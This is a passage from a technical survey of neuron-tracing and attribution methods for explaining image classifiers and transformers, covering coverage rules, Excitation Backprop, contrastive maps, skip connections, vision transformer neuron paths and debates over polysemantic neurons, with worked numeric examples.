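A coverage rule keeps as many neurons as it takes to account for a set share of the evidence. It can therefore suit both a neuron that depends on one input and a neuron that depends on a hundred, which a fixed number can't. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use such a rule to study programs that learn by trial and reward, including some that play Atari games. They use LRP to measure how relevant each neuron in the last hidden layer is to the output, and keep the smallest set that covers at least *q* = 90% of the total relevance. In the game-playing networks, this layer has 512 neurons. They then make a separate map for each neuron they kept and add up the relevance that falls on each object, such as the ball or the paddle.

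For the games, Beylier and colleagues use a version of LRP that ignores negative contributions. In the small network, it would give the first neuron 60% of class A's relevance and the second 40%, so a 90% rule would keep both neurons and a 50% rule would keep only the first. They filter neurons only in this one layer, to save computing time and reduce noise. They varied *q* between 10% and 100%, but their stated conclusion is about their other setting, the number of images they average over.

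Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, apply coverage at every layer to detect images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. Such images activate unusual paths through the network. For each winner, the program keeps the fewest contributions that add up to a share θ of the winner's value before ReLU. With θ = 0.5, the traces of all the training images together used 17.2% of the connections in VGG-16 and 41.7% in Inception-v4, a later and more complex network. The trace of a single image is much smaller.

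For class A in the small network, θ = 0.5 means the trace must account for at least 3.5 of the score of 7. The first neuron contributes 6, so it is enough on its own, and pixel 1 is enough at the next layer because it supplies more than half of that neuron's value. At θ = 0.7, the trace also includes pixel 2. At θ = 0.9, it includes both neurons and all three pixels.

Negative contributions have the opposite effect under the coverage rule from the one they have in STNet. They reduce the winner's value and so lower the total that the positive contributions have to reach. For class B, the first neuron's 4.5 already exceeds the whole score of 3.5, so the trace never reaches the third neuron, even at θ = 1. The two rules can therefore disagree most when positive and negative contributions are most mixed. In the earlier example with ten contributions close to 1, adding −8.5 raises the number of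 winners from one to nine in STNet but lowers it from five to one under the coverage rule with θ = 0.5.

Keeping a large share of each neuron's value at every layer can still explain only a small share of the class score, because the shares multiply. Suppose no contribution is negative and a trace keeps exactly 90% of each neuron's value through VGG-16's sixteen layers. The remaining paths then account for 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, of the class score. At 50% per layer, they account for about 0.0015%.

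In *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues (2024) drop the least relevant neurons at each layer above the pixels. The dropped neurons together hold up to a share *p* of the relevance, which the method redistributes among the others. It treats positive and negative relevance separately, so strong evidence against the class survives. They measured the effect of varying *p* from 0 to 95% on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using photographs with precise outlines of the objects.

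Localisation improved steeply while *p* was below 20%. At higher values it fell again, because pruning began to remove relevance from the object itself. To estimate faithfulness, Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues disturbed the pixels in order of relevance and recorded how quickly the class score dropped. In most settings, faithfulness was slightly worse than without pruning. The loss came mainly from the less important pixels, and the researchers consider it small compared with the gain in localisation. Still, a user who picks *p* for the best localisation will usually give up some faithfulness.

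This can happen in the small network. LRP's basic rule, which distributes relevance in proportion to contributions, gives the three pixels 0, 4 and 3 for class A. If *p* is 50%, the program drops the second neuron and transfers its relevance to the first, so the pixels get about 2.7, 4.3 and 0. The total is still 7, but pixel 3 no longer appears on the map, and pixel 1 now looks relevant even though its effects on the score cancel out.

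How much a trace should keep also depends on what it has to explain. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) studied this in ten language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They set one limit for the whole trace instead of a number per layer. Starting from the output, their program repeatedly added the strongest connection within reach until the trace hit the limit. They then ran the model with only these connections and compared its prediction with the full model's.

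About 0.1% of the connections were enough to recover the most likely next word. Recovering 40 to 60% of the total probability took about 1%, and going beyond that took roughly ten times as many. These percentages don't carry over to image classifiers, partly because a single connection in this study can carry the output of a whole block of neurons. Still, a trace that accounts only for the winning class can probably be much smaller than one that accounts for every class's score. Inputs with less certain predictions also required more connections, so any fixed number will be too small for some inputs and larger than necessary for others.

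### The rules side by side

The table shows which pixels each rule marks for class A in the small network. For methods that produce a shaded map, a pixel counts as marked if its final value is above zero.

| Source | What the rule keeps | Settings | Pixels marked for class A | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mopuri and colleagues | All positive contributors in fully connected layers, one channel per winner in convolutional layers, at the winner's own position | None | 1 and 2 (1 and 3 if the trace moves to the largest activation instead) | Weak contributors count as much as strong ones |
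| Biparva and Tsotsos | Enough positive contributions to outweigh the negative ones, then outliers or one connected region | Offset, weight of region size, stopping layer | 1 | Drops evidence outside the main region |
| Balu and colleagues | The top *k* channels, and neurons above a threshold τ | *k* and τ | All at τ = 10, 1 and 2 at 15, only 1 at 20 | Loses features at low *k*, adds noise at high *k* |
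| Bojarski and colleagues | Everything, averaged over channels | None | All | Gives the same map for every class |
| Beylier and colleagues | The fewest neurons in the last hidden layer that cover *q* of the relevance | *q* | All at 90%, 1 and 2 at 50% | Leaves the layers below unfiltered |
| Qiu and colleagues | The fewest contributions that reach a share θ of each winner's value | θ | All at 0.9, 1 and 2 at 0.7, only 1 at 0.5 | Covers little of the score after many layers |
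| Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues | Everything except the least relevant share *p* in each layer | *p* | 2 and 3 at 0%, 1 and 2 at 50% | Removes parts of the object at high *p* |

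## Sharing the signal among neurons instead of picking winners

A rule that keeps only the strongest neuron treats a narrow win like a wide one. If two neurons contribute 6 and 5.9 to a class, the trace follows the first and ignores the second. Excitation Backprop, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2016, instead gives each neuron a probability of winning at each step. This probability is proportional to the neuron's contribution, and negative contributions don't count. The map shows each neuron's total probability of winning, which the program computes exactly, without random draws.

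Zhang and colleagues started from Selective Tuning, which either selects a neuron or rejects it. They wanted graded values because these can capture small differences between the maps for two classes, which the second half of their method depends on.

### Choosing the winner by chance

Suppose neuron *i* has won in the upper layer. The next winner is one of the neurons that feed it, and the probability that it is neuron *j* is

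P(*j* | *i*) = *a*ⱼ*w*ⱼᵢ⁺ / Σₖ *a*ₖ*w*ₖᵢ⁺

Here *a*ⱼ is the activation of neuron *j*, and *w*ⱼᵢ⁺ is the weight from *j* to *i*, or zero if that weight is negative. The sum runs over the neurons *k* that feed *i*. The formula gives each neuron its share of the positive contributions to *i* and ignores the bias. If a neuron receives no positive contributions, the program sets the probabilities below it to zero, so the signal that reached this neuron disappears.

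One of the method's two assumptions is that activations are never negative, which ReLU guarantees. A neuron connected by a negative weight can therefore only inhibit the neuron above, so Zhang and colleagues exclude it from the competition. If activations could be negative, some of the shares could be negative too, and so could not be probabilities.

The other assumption, which Selective Tuning also makes, is that each neuron detects a visual feature and responds more strongly when the detection is more confident. The weight then measures how much the upper neuron depends on the feature, and the activation measures how clearly the feature appears in the image.

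A neuron can win through several neurons above it, so the program multiplies the probability of each higher neuron by the share it gives to the lower one, then adds up the products. Zhang and colleagues call the total the marginal winning probability.

For class A in the small network, the positive contributions are 6 and 4, so the first neuron wins with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. The third has a negative weight, so it can't win. Pixel 1 contributes 2 to the first neuron's activation of 3 and pixel 2 contributes 1, so the neuron passes 0.4 to pixel 1 and 0.2 to pixel 2. The second neuron passes 0.1 to pixel 2 and 0.3 to pixel 3. The map for class A is therefore 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

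For class B, the positive contributions are 4.5 from the first neuron and 3 from the third, so their shares are again 0.6 and 0.4. The third neuron passes all of its 0.4 to pixel 1, the only pixel to which it has a positive weight. The map is 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

Pixel 1 ranks first in both maps. As in the greedy trace, this ranking overstates its importance for class A, because the competition excludes the third neuron, which cancels pixel 1's support.

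### A random walk through the network

The probabilities above also define a random walk that starts at the output, moves down one layer at a time, and ends in the lowest layer. For class A, it ends at pixel 1 in 40% of cases. This is an absorbing Markov chain, and a standard matrix formula gives the expected number of visits to each position. A network of this kind has no loops, so the walk visits a neuron at most once, and the expected number of visits equals the probability of a visit. The program can therefore compute these probabilities layer by layer, from the output down, without the large matrix.

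The walker can also start at a randomly chosen output. If it starts at A or B with equal probability, the map is the average of the two class maps, which is 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. The map is a linear function of the starting signal, so a weighted sum of maps needs only one backward pass.

For a whole layer, Zhang and colleagues write the calculation as

Pₙ = Aₙ ⊙ (W⁺ (Pₙ₋₁ ⊘ (W⁺ᵀ Aₙ)))

Pₙ₋₁ and Pₙ hold the winning probabilities in the upper and lower layers, Aₙ holds the lower activations, and W⁺ holds the positive weights. The symbols ⊙ and ⊘ stand for multiplying and dividing entry by entry. From the small network's neurons to its pixels, the calculation for class A takes four steps:

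1. Run the layer forward with only the positive weights. The pixels (2, 1, 3) give (3, 4, 4). The third neuron gets 4 instead of its activation of 3, because its negative weight is missing.
2. Divide the neurons' probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) by these totals, which gives (0.2, 0.1, 0).
3. Send the result back through the positive weights, which gives (0.2, 0.3, 0.1).
4. Multiply by the pixel values, which gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

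Steps 1 and 3 are an ordinary forward and backward operation, so the method takes about twice as much computation per layer as computing a gradient.

Max pooling works as in *CNN Fixations*. Average pooling follows the general rule, so in a window with activations 3 and 4, the two neurons receive 3/7 and 4/7 of the signal.

Unlike in the example, the method normally stops before the pixels, because zero-centred images contain negative values, which violate the first assumption. Zhang and colleagues add up the probabilities over the channels of an intermediate layer and enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image. They chose each network's layer using a separate set of images; in VGG-16 it was the fourth pooling layer. For networks whose activations can be negative but have a lower limit, they propose shifting the activations so that the lowest possible value becomes zero. Their printed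 formula mistakenly adds the limit λ instead of subtracting it, which would make negative values even lower for an activation function with a minimum of −1.

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), Samek, Montavon and colleagues point out that the rule is identical to one variant of LRP. LRP starts with the class score instead of 1, so for class A it gives 2.8, 2.1 and 2.1, which is the same map multiplied by seven. Its general rule multiplies the positive shares by a number α and the negative shares by β, and Excitation Backprop is the case where α = 1 and β = 0. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on the older network CaffeNet, while the variant without negative shares was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet.

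The match gives the rule a second justification. Samek and colleagues derive the rule by gradually switching off the inputs that support a neuron until its relevance almost vanishes, then estimating how much of the change each input accounts for. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) object that this derivation requires each neuron's relevance to equal its activation, which is untrue below the last layer. In the small network, for example, the first neuron has an activation of 3 and a relevance of 4.2. Samek and colleagues assume only that relevance is the activation times a roughly constant factor, which is easier to satisfy but still an approximation.

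### Subtracting the evidence against the class

Gu and colleagues applied this LRP rule to a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, using a different rule only in the first layer. VGG-16's maps for the two classes were almost the same, and each marked both animals. Zhang and colleagues showed a similar failure in GoogLeNet, where the map for "elephant" also marked the zebra.

Their remedy is to add an imaginary output for "not this class", with the same connections as the real output but every sign reversed. Neurons that lowered the class score now support the imaginary output, and neurons that raised it are excluded. The program computes a map for each output, subtracts the imaginary output's map from the real output's map, and replaces negative values with zero.

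For class A, the reversed weights are −2, −1 and 1. Only the third neuron has a positive weight, so it wins with probability 1 and passes the whole signal to pixel 1. The map for "not A" is 1, 0 and 0.

| Map | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Not A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A minus not A | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Not B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
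| B minus not B | 0.8 | −0.05 | −0.75 |

Setting negative values to zero leaves pixels 2 and 3 in the contrastive map for class A and only pixel 1 in the map for class B. These maps don't overlap, whereas the plain maps both marked pixels 1 and 2.

Because the map is linear in the signal, the program can subtract near the top and pass only the difference down through the remaining layers. For class A, the differences at the three neurons are 0.6, 0.4 and −1, and passing them down gives the same −0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.excitation_backprop* uses two passes. The first runs with the signs of the last layer's weights reversed and stores the signal at a layer that the user selects. The second runs with the normal weights and subtracts the stored signal at that layer.

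### Why the two maps need the same total

Evidence that supports both outputs can cancel only if the two signals are on the same scale. For class A, the positive contributions add up to 10 and the negative ones to −3. If the program passed down these raw numbers from the top layer and used shares only below it, pixel 1 would gain 4 through the first neuron and lose 3 through the third, leaving it on the map with a value of 1. Normalisation gives each side a total of 1, so the stronger side can't outweigh the other. The difference between the two maps then adds up to zero, so some positive values remain after truncation unless the maps are identical.

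Zhang and colleagues tested this with GoogLeNet on the difficult part of VOC07, a standard collection of photographs. In these images, the object covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one object of another category is present. They measured how often the brightest point of the map lay on the right object. The full method scored 70.6%. When they removed the normalisation from every layer, the score fell to 41.6%. When they computed the two maps without normalisation, then divided each map by its total before subtracting, the score was 58.1%.

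Both reduced versions did worse than the plain map without contrast, which scored 60.4% on the same images. The version with no normalisation did slightly worse than always pointing at the centre of the image, which scored 42.6%. The main results list 72.3% for the full method on the same network and images. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but it is small compared with the losses in the reduced versions.

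Normalising only the finished maps leaves an error from the layers in between. Without shares, the program multiplies the signal by activations and weights at every step, so neurons with large inputs gain more than they should. In the small network, the first and second neurons would start with 6 and 4, and the pixels would receive 12, 10 and 12. Dividing by the total gives 0.35, 0.29 and 0.35, so pixel 3 rises to match pixel 1 only because the second neuron has a larger total input than the first. In a deep network, these errors can build up over many layers.

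The same subtraction did not help two other methods. The gradient of "not A" is the gradient of A with its signs reversed, so a map that shows only the size of the gradient is identical for both, and the difference is blank. Class activation mapping adds up the channels of the last convolutional layer, each multiplied by its weight to the class. Its map for "not A" is also the map for A with reversed signs, so subtracting it leaves the brightest point where it was, and the score stayed at 61.9%. Deconvolution, which drops negative signals on the way back to the image, improved from 49.4% to 67.7% when Zhang and colleagues divided each map by its total before subtracting. The subtraction seems to help when a method has discarded the evidence against a class, because the second map restores it.

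The map for "not A" brings back the third neuron's negative weight at full strength, however weak it was. Suppose that neuron's weight to class A were −0.1 instead of −1. The neuron would lower the score by only 0.3, and pixel 1 would make the largest net contribution to A, at 3.6. But the third neuron would still be the only one to support "not A", so the map for "not A" would remain 1, 0 and 0, and pixel 1 would still disappear from the contrastive map.

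### Contrast with the network's other classes

A user may prefer a comparison with the other classes the network could have chosen, since "not this class" isn't one of its outputs. Gu and colleagues tried both kinds of comparison. One version of their contrastive LRP reverses the weights, as Zhang and colleagues do. The other spreads the class score equally over all the other classes and subtracts the resulting map. In the small network, B is the only other class. If the program uses the sharing rule throughout, the difference between the two maps is −0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. Pixel 3 now stands out, which makes sense because it adds 3 to the score for A and takes 3 away from the score for B.

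Contrast also helped the maps locate pixels that affect the class score. When Gu and colleagues covered a small patch around the brightest point, AlexNet's score for the class dropped by 0.209 with the second contrastive version, compared with 0.162 for ordinary LRP. In VGG-16 the gain was much smaller (0.384 against 0.371). They also report that maps for similar classes remain similar.

With a thousand classes, an equal spread gives the closest rival hardly any weight. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) weights each rival by its softmax share among the other classes. If three rivals have scores of 5, 3 and 0, their weights are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01.

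Their argument for using real classes also reveals a weakness in using the imaginary class "not A". Adding the same amount to all of a neuron's class weights raises every score equally, so the probabilities don't change for any image. An explanation of the network's choice shouldn't change either. In the small network, raising the third neuron's weights by 1 changes them from −1 and 1 to 0 and 2. The scores rise from 7 and 3.5 to 10 and 6.5, and class A keeps its probability of 97%. But no neuron supports "not A" any more, so nothing is subtracted. The contrastive map for A becomes 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and pixel 1, which was invisible before, is now the brightest.

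Replacing "not A" with B wouldn't be enough to fix this, because the sharing rule still drops negative weights before the subtraction. If the method keeps the signs, the change in weights doesn't affect the result. Adding up the path values for each pixel gives 0, 4 and 3 for class A, and 7, −0.5 and −3 for class B. The difference is −7, 4.5 and 6 both before and after the change, which adds up to 3.5, the margin between the two scores. Wang and Wang prove that for gradients and several related methods, the weighted contrast is equivalent to explaining the probability instead of the score.

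Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments with their own code. They used a VGG-16 trained to tell bird species apart and selected images in which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. When only the top two species were compared, the second had an average probability of 0.288. They kept the areas that the heat map marked as positive for this species and blurred the rest. This raised the average to 0.461 with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based relative of class activation mapping, and to 0.759 with the weighted contrastive version. The numbers closely matched the original ones, but the heat maps looked different, and one of the original equations contained errors. Neither team tested Excitation Backprop, so the result supports contrast between real classes in general and only indirectly supports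 the version with an imaginary output.

*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) divides the margin between two classes among automatically extracted visual concepts instead of pixels. *Explainable Face Recognition* (2020) keeps the contrastive map only where the plain map has its highest values. This can remove places that have little to do with either output but slightly favour one of them.

### Compared with a hard trace

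Graded values make the map less sensitive to near ties. If the second neuron's contribution to class A rose from 4 to 6.1, a trace that keeps one winner per layer would switch from pixel 1 to pixel 3. In Excitation Backprop, the second neuron's share would rise from 0.4 to about 0.5, and all three pixels would stay on the map. The method also needs no threshold. Halving every pixel value in the small network leaves all the shares unchanged, whereas the same change emptied the map from Balu and colleagues' method.

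Unlike most hard traces, the contrastive version has a direct way to remove whatever supports both the class and its opposite. Zhang and colleagues found that it was better than the plain map at pointing to one object among several, but worse at outlining a whole object, because it usually marks only the most distinctive part. It also can't restore differences that the plain rule loses on the way down. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) finds that the signals for different starting points become more alike with depth.

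The shares don't show how strong the evidence was. A class with a single positive contribution of 0.1 and many large negative ones gets a plain map that sums to 1, just as the predicted class does. LRP keeps this information because it starts with the score.

A user who wants to inspect individual neurons also loses the short list that a hard trace provides. Every active neuron with an unbroken positive route to the output gets a share, however small, and VGG-16's first convolutional layer alone has 3.2 million neurons (64 channels of 224 by 224). The program could list the neurons with the highest probabilities, but the user would have to decide where to cut off the list. The finished map also doesn't show the routes. Pixel 2's 0.3 for class A combines 0.2 from the first neuron and 0.1 from the second, but the map shows only the sum.

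## Crossing skip connections, recurrent units and attention layers

In VGG-16, every layer takes its input from the layer directly below, so a trace has only one route through the layers. Many later networks split the signal into branches and join them again, so a trace needs a rule for each junction. Mopuri and colleagues give such rules for three designs and for a program that writes captions. How much evidence the rules discard depends on whether the network stacks the branches side by side or adds them together.

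### Stacked branches and added branches

GoogLeNet consists of Inception modules, which run filters of several sizes in parallel and stack the resulting channels. Its first module produces 64 channels with one-by-one filters, 128 with three-by-three filters, 32 with five-by-five filters and 32 from a pooling branch. Each channel comes from exactly one branch, so if the winning neuron lies in channel 100, the trace enters the three-by-three branch and continues with the ordinary convolutional rule.

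DenseNet also stacks channels, but each layer passes on all the channels it received along with the ones it computed. If the winning neuron is in a copied channel, the trace moves to the same channel and position one layer down. If the channel is new, the convolutional rule applies. The trace loses nothing by ignoring the other branches at either kind of junction, because they contributed nothing to the winning neuron.

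In each ResNet block, a skip connection carries the input past a few convolutions, and the network adds it to their output. A neuron after this addition therefore has two sources, and the trace follows the larger one.

Suppose the skip connection supplies 5 and the computed branch 4, for an activation of 9. The trace follows the skip connection and discards the branch, which supplied 44% of the activation. Excitation Backprop would divide the 9 into shares of 5/9 and 4/9. If the branch had supplied 5.1, the trace would have gone through the convolutions and discarded the skip connection. If the branch had supplied −4, the activation would be 1. The trace would still follow the skip connection, and the user wouldn't learn that the branch had removed four fifths of the signal.

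The losses multiply from block to block. After five blocks that all split 5 to 4, the route along the skip connections accounts for about 5% of the activation at the top, and ResNet-101, which Mopuri and colleagues tested, has 33 blocks. The rule also favours the skip connection. Each block ends with a ReLU, so the value entering the next one is never negative, and the trace follows the computed branch only if that branch adds more than the incoming value. If a block raises an activation from 5 to 9, the trace still follows the skip connection and omits the block's computation.

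### The gates of a captioning network

Show and Tell is a program that describes a photograph in a sentence. A convolutional network condenses the photograph into a list of numbers, and an LSTM then produces the words. An LSTM is a recurrent unit, which means that it runs once per word and passes its state on to the next step. It also keeps a memory *c*, which it updates as follows:

*c*ₜ = *f* × *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i* × *h*

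*m*ₜ = *o* × *c*ₜ

The unit computes the forget gate *f*, the input gate *i*, the output gate *o* and the new content *h* from weighted sums of the current input and the previous state. The gates lie between 0 and 1, and the new content lies between −1 and 1. The network predicts the next word from the state *m*.

The trace starts at the largest number in the final state. It goes back through the three gates and the new content separately, keeping the positive contributors as in a fully connected layer. It then merges the results into one list of selected numbers in the previous state. It repeats this for every word until it reaches the numbers that represent the photograph, then continues back through the convolutional network.

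Contribution works poorly for gates because they multiply two activations. If the input gate *i* is 0.5 and the new content *h* is 0.8, their product adds 0.4 to the memory, and setting either one to zero removes all of it. There is no natural way to divide the 0.4 between them. A neuron that opens a gate can also lower the memory. If the new content is −0.8, raising the input gate from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the product from −0.4 to −0.72, but the trace still counts the neuron that opened the gate as support.

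Mopuri and colleagues show a few captioned photographs in which the dots cover the objects the caption names. But the largest number in the state doesn't belong to any particular word, so the map applies to the whole caption, and a user can't tell from it whether the word "dog" came from the dog. The Grad-CAM maps they show for comparison explain a different captioning program, so the maps may differ because the programs do.

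### Neurons that later layers discard

Sometimes a user wants a map for an intermediate layer, to see where the evidence was at that stage. Grad-CAM and similar methods can build one from the activations of the forward pass. Liao, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Neuron Abandoning Attention Flow*, object that many of these activations never reach the output. Max pooling can discard an active neuron because a neighbour has a larger value, or the neuron may feed only neurons that ReLU sets to zero. Liao and colleagues call such neurons abandoned and exclude them from the map.

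In their example, a three-by-three filter covers a six-by-six grid at sixteen positions. After ReLU and max pooling, only four of the sixteen outputs remain. Counting repeats, the filter takes 16×9 = 144 inputs, and 108 of them go into outputs that the network then drops. Excluding abandoned neurons removes twelve of the sixteen neurons just below the pooling layer but only three of the 36 in the grid below that, because the four remaining outputs still depend on the other 33.

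The method finds the values for the map by running each layer in reverse. At a pooling layer, it returns the maximum to its stored position and fills the other positions with zeros. At a convolution, it solves the equations for the inputs that would produce the given outputs. It then weights the result by coefficients computed from gradients.

Solving the equations can produce an image different from the one the network was given. Suppose the three-pixel network had a pooling step that kept the larger activation in its first channel. It would keep the second neuron's 4 and drop the first neuron's 3, so the method would continue down with 0, 4 and 3. Solving the equations would then give pixel values of 1, −1 and 5 instead of the real 2, 1 and 3. This solution is an image that would have left the first neuron at zero, rather than the part of the real image that mattered.

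Liao and colleagues write that no earlier method removes abandoned neurons. This is true of the class activation maps they criticise, but *CNN Fixations* and Excitation Backprop already skip the neurons that max pooling discards.

### Neuron paths in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one by a list of numbers, called a token. ViT-B-16, a common version, uses 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. An additional class token, which corresponds to no patch, gathers information for predicting the label. Each layer has two parts, each with a skip connection around it. The attention part gives every token a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately with ordinary neurons.

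In an attention average, each patch contributes its attention weight times its value. If a token gives a weight of 0.7 to a patch with value 2 and 0.3 to a patch with value 5, the contributions are 1.4 and 1.5, so the patch with less attention contributes more. But the network also computes these weights from the image, so a trace that treats them as fixed leaves out why the token attended to those patches. The gates of an LSTM present the same difficulty.

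Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, leave out the attention layers and look for one influential neuron in each feed-forward part. They first ranked neurons individually in ViT-B-16 and in MAE-B-16, a nearly identical network that learned by filling in hidden parts of images. The layers that held most of the influential neurons in one network held few in the other. Ranking neurons individually can therefore skip whole layers, so Wang and colleagues score neurons jointly and require one from every layer.

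Their joint score measures how the probability of the correct label responds as the selected neurons rise together from zero to their actual activations. At each of 20 steps, the program computes the gradient for every selected neuron, which is the rate at which the probability changes with that neuron's activation. With activations *a* and gradients *g*, the score for *N* neurons is

(*a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ) × the average over the steps of (*g*₁ + … + *g*ₙ), with *n* = *N*

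The joint score isn't the amount by which the neurons raise the probability. In the small network, if we use the score for class A instead of a probability, the gradients for the first two neurons are their weights, 2 and 1. Their joint score is (3 + 4) × (2 + 1) = 21, although they add only 10 to the class score. The joint score is higher because the formula multiplies each neuron's activation by the other neuron's gradient as well as its own. Wang and colleagues report a joint score of 1.0086 for the larger network ViT-L-32, but a change in probability cannot exceed 1.

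Like the backward traces, the search is greedy. It begins at the layer nearest the image and keeps the neuron with the highest score. In the next layer, it scores every neuron together with the one already chosen, and it repeats this up to the output. ViT-B-16 has twelve layers with 3,072 of these neurons each, so the search scores 36,864 candidates instead of 3,072¹² complete paths.

Wang and colleagues then set the chosen neurons' activations to zero or doubled them. For comparison, they did the same to the most active neuron in each layer and to the neurons on a path found with a method Lu and colleagues developed for language models. The table gives the change in accuracy.

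| Network | Change | Most active neurons | Lu and colleagues' method | Neuron path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B-16 | Set to zero | +0.07% | −0.50% | −2.40% |
| ViT-B-16 | Doubled | −0.33% | +0.46% | +2.04% |
| ViT-B-32 | Set to zero | −0.15% | −1.24% | −3.81% |
| ViT-B-32 | Doubled | −0.45% | +0.83% | +3.06% |
| ViT-L-32 | Set to zero | +0.16% | −1.41% | −5.28% |
| ViT-L-32 | Doubled | −0.86% | +1.12% | +5.02% |
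| MAE-B-16 | Set to zero | −2.80% | −15.67% | −26.50% |
| MAE-B-16 | Doubled | −1.00% | +4.15% | +7.28% |

The most active neurons hardly matter in the three ViT networks, which is further evidence against tracing by activation alone. In MAE-B-16, by contrast, removing twelve neurons lowers accuracy by about a quarter. The gains from doubling are not very surprising, because the search picks neurons that raise the probability of the correct label. Nobody could use this to improve a classifier without already knowing the correct labels.

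Images of the same class tended to share neurons on their paths. Wang and colleagues counted how often each neuron appeared on the paths for a class and compared the counts between classes. For three randomly chosen classes, the classes with the most similar counts were mostly similar in meaning. Classes with similar meanings also tend to look alike, so this doesn't show whether the neurons respond to the category or to its appearance.

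In a pruning test, Wang and colleagues used 80% of the images to find the neurons that appeared most often in the paths for each class. On the remaining images, they kept these neurons and set a random 10% to 100% of the others to zero. Accuracy held up well and was highest when they protected only five neurons per layer. They conclude that most of the neurons are redundant.

There are two reasons for caution. The description suggests that each test image kept the neurons for its own class, in which case the choice of neurons revealed the correct class. That would also explain why protecting more neurons made the results worse, since the added neurons are less specific to the class. The pruning also left the attention layers and skip connections intact, so a large part of the network still worked.

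A neuron path also doesn't identify a location in the image, because the method doesn't trace attention, the only part of a transformer that moves information between patches. Wang and colleagues name this as a limitation.

### Tracing a whole feature vector

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, trace feature vectors rather than single neurons. A feature vector is the set of activations of all the channels at one position. They hold that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things and that a concept corresponds to a pattern across channels.

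The program splits each vector into the parts supplied by the positions below. A part's share is its inner product with the whole vector (the sum of the products of matching entries), divided by the whole vector's inner product with itself. The shares add up to 1. The program combines them layer by layer into a map of the pixels that produced the vector, which Kim and colleagues call the instance-specific effective receptive field, or iERF.

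At the left position of the small network, the two filters give the vector (3, 3), to which pixel 1 contributes (2, 4) and pixel 2 contributes (1, −1). Pixel 1's share is (2×3 + 4×3) / (3×3 + 3×3) = 18/18 = 1, and pixel 2's is (1×3 − 1×3) / 18 = 0, so the map attributes the vector entirely to pixel 1.

For class A, the opposite is true. Its weights on the two channels are 2 and −1, so through this vector pixel 1 adds 2×2 − 4×1 = 0 to the class score and pixel 2 adds 1×2 + 1×1 = 3. The shares show how much of the vector came from each pixel, but not which part of it affected the class score. Kim and colleagues take the class into account only at the top of the convolutional part, where they weight each position by its contribution to the class, estimated as in Grad-CAM, minus its average contribution to all classes.

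They tested the method on 752 photographs. The brightest point of their most detailed map lay on the object in 92.5% of cases with VGG-16 and 95.3% with ResNet-50. For the LRP rule that is equivalent to Excitation Backprop, the figure fell from 85.5% with VGG-16 to 54.3% with ResNet-50. Kim and colleagues attribute such drops to skip connections, but the two networks also differ in other ways, and Grad-CAM scored about 94.5% on both.

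For vision transformers, they treat each token as a feature vector and replace the sharing ratios with AttnLRP, a version of LRP with rules for attention. They studied features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each token as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. One feature seemed to stand for despair. In one photograph, its strongest token lay on an irrelevant patch of background, but tracing that token back led to spilled pills. Another feature responded to the number three. Its strongest tokens lay in seemingly arbitrary places, but tracing them back led to three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third.

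To check such maps, Kim and colleagues added patches to a blank image in order of importance and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. It generally returned faster when they followed the traced order than when they started with the patches where the feature was most active. So in a transformer, a winning neuron's position is a poor guide to the patches that activated it. *CNN Fixations* keeps the same row and column when it traces back through a convolution. In a transformer, that rule could put the dot on the background instead of the pills.

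### Whether one neuron has one meaning

Kim and colleagues base their case for vectors on the widespread view that neural networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron has to serve several. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) starts from the same view. The best-known example of a neuron with several meanings is one in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A trace for "tabby cat" through this neuron would still lead to the pixels that activated it in the photograph being classified, so the positions on a map can still be correct. But because the neurons have mixed meanings, a user can't explain the label by listing the ones on the trace.

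In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread these examples. Cammarata studied both image and language networks. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after the network was retrained with newer design improvements, at the same size and on the same data. Smaller versions of the network didn't mix unrelated things either, but had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

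Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main role, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are treated separately. The figure depends on the threshold below which activations are ignored, and on what counts as one role. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* reports a reply from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers it little more than a hunch.

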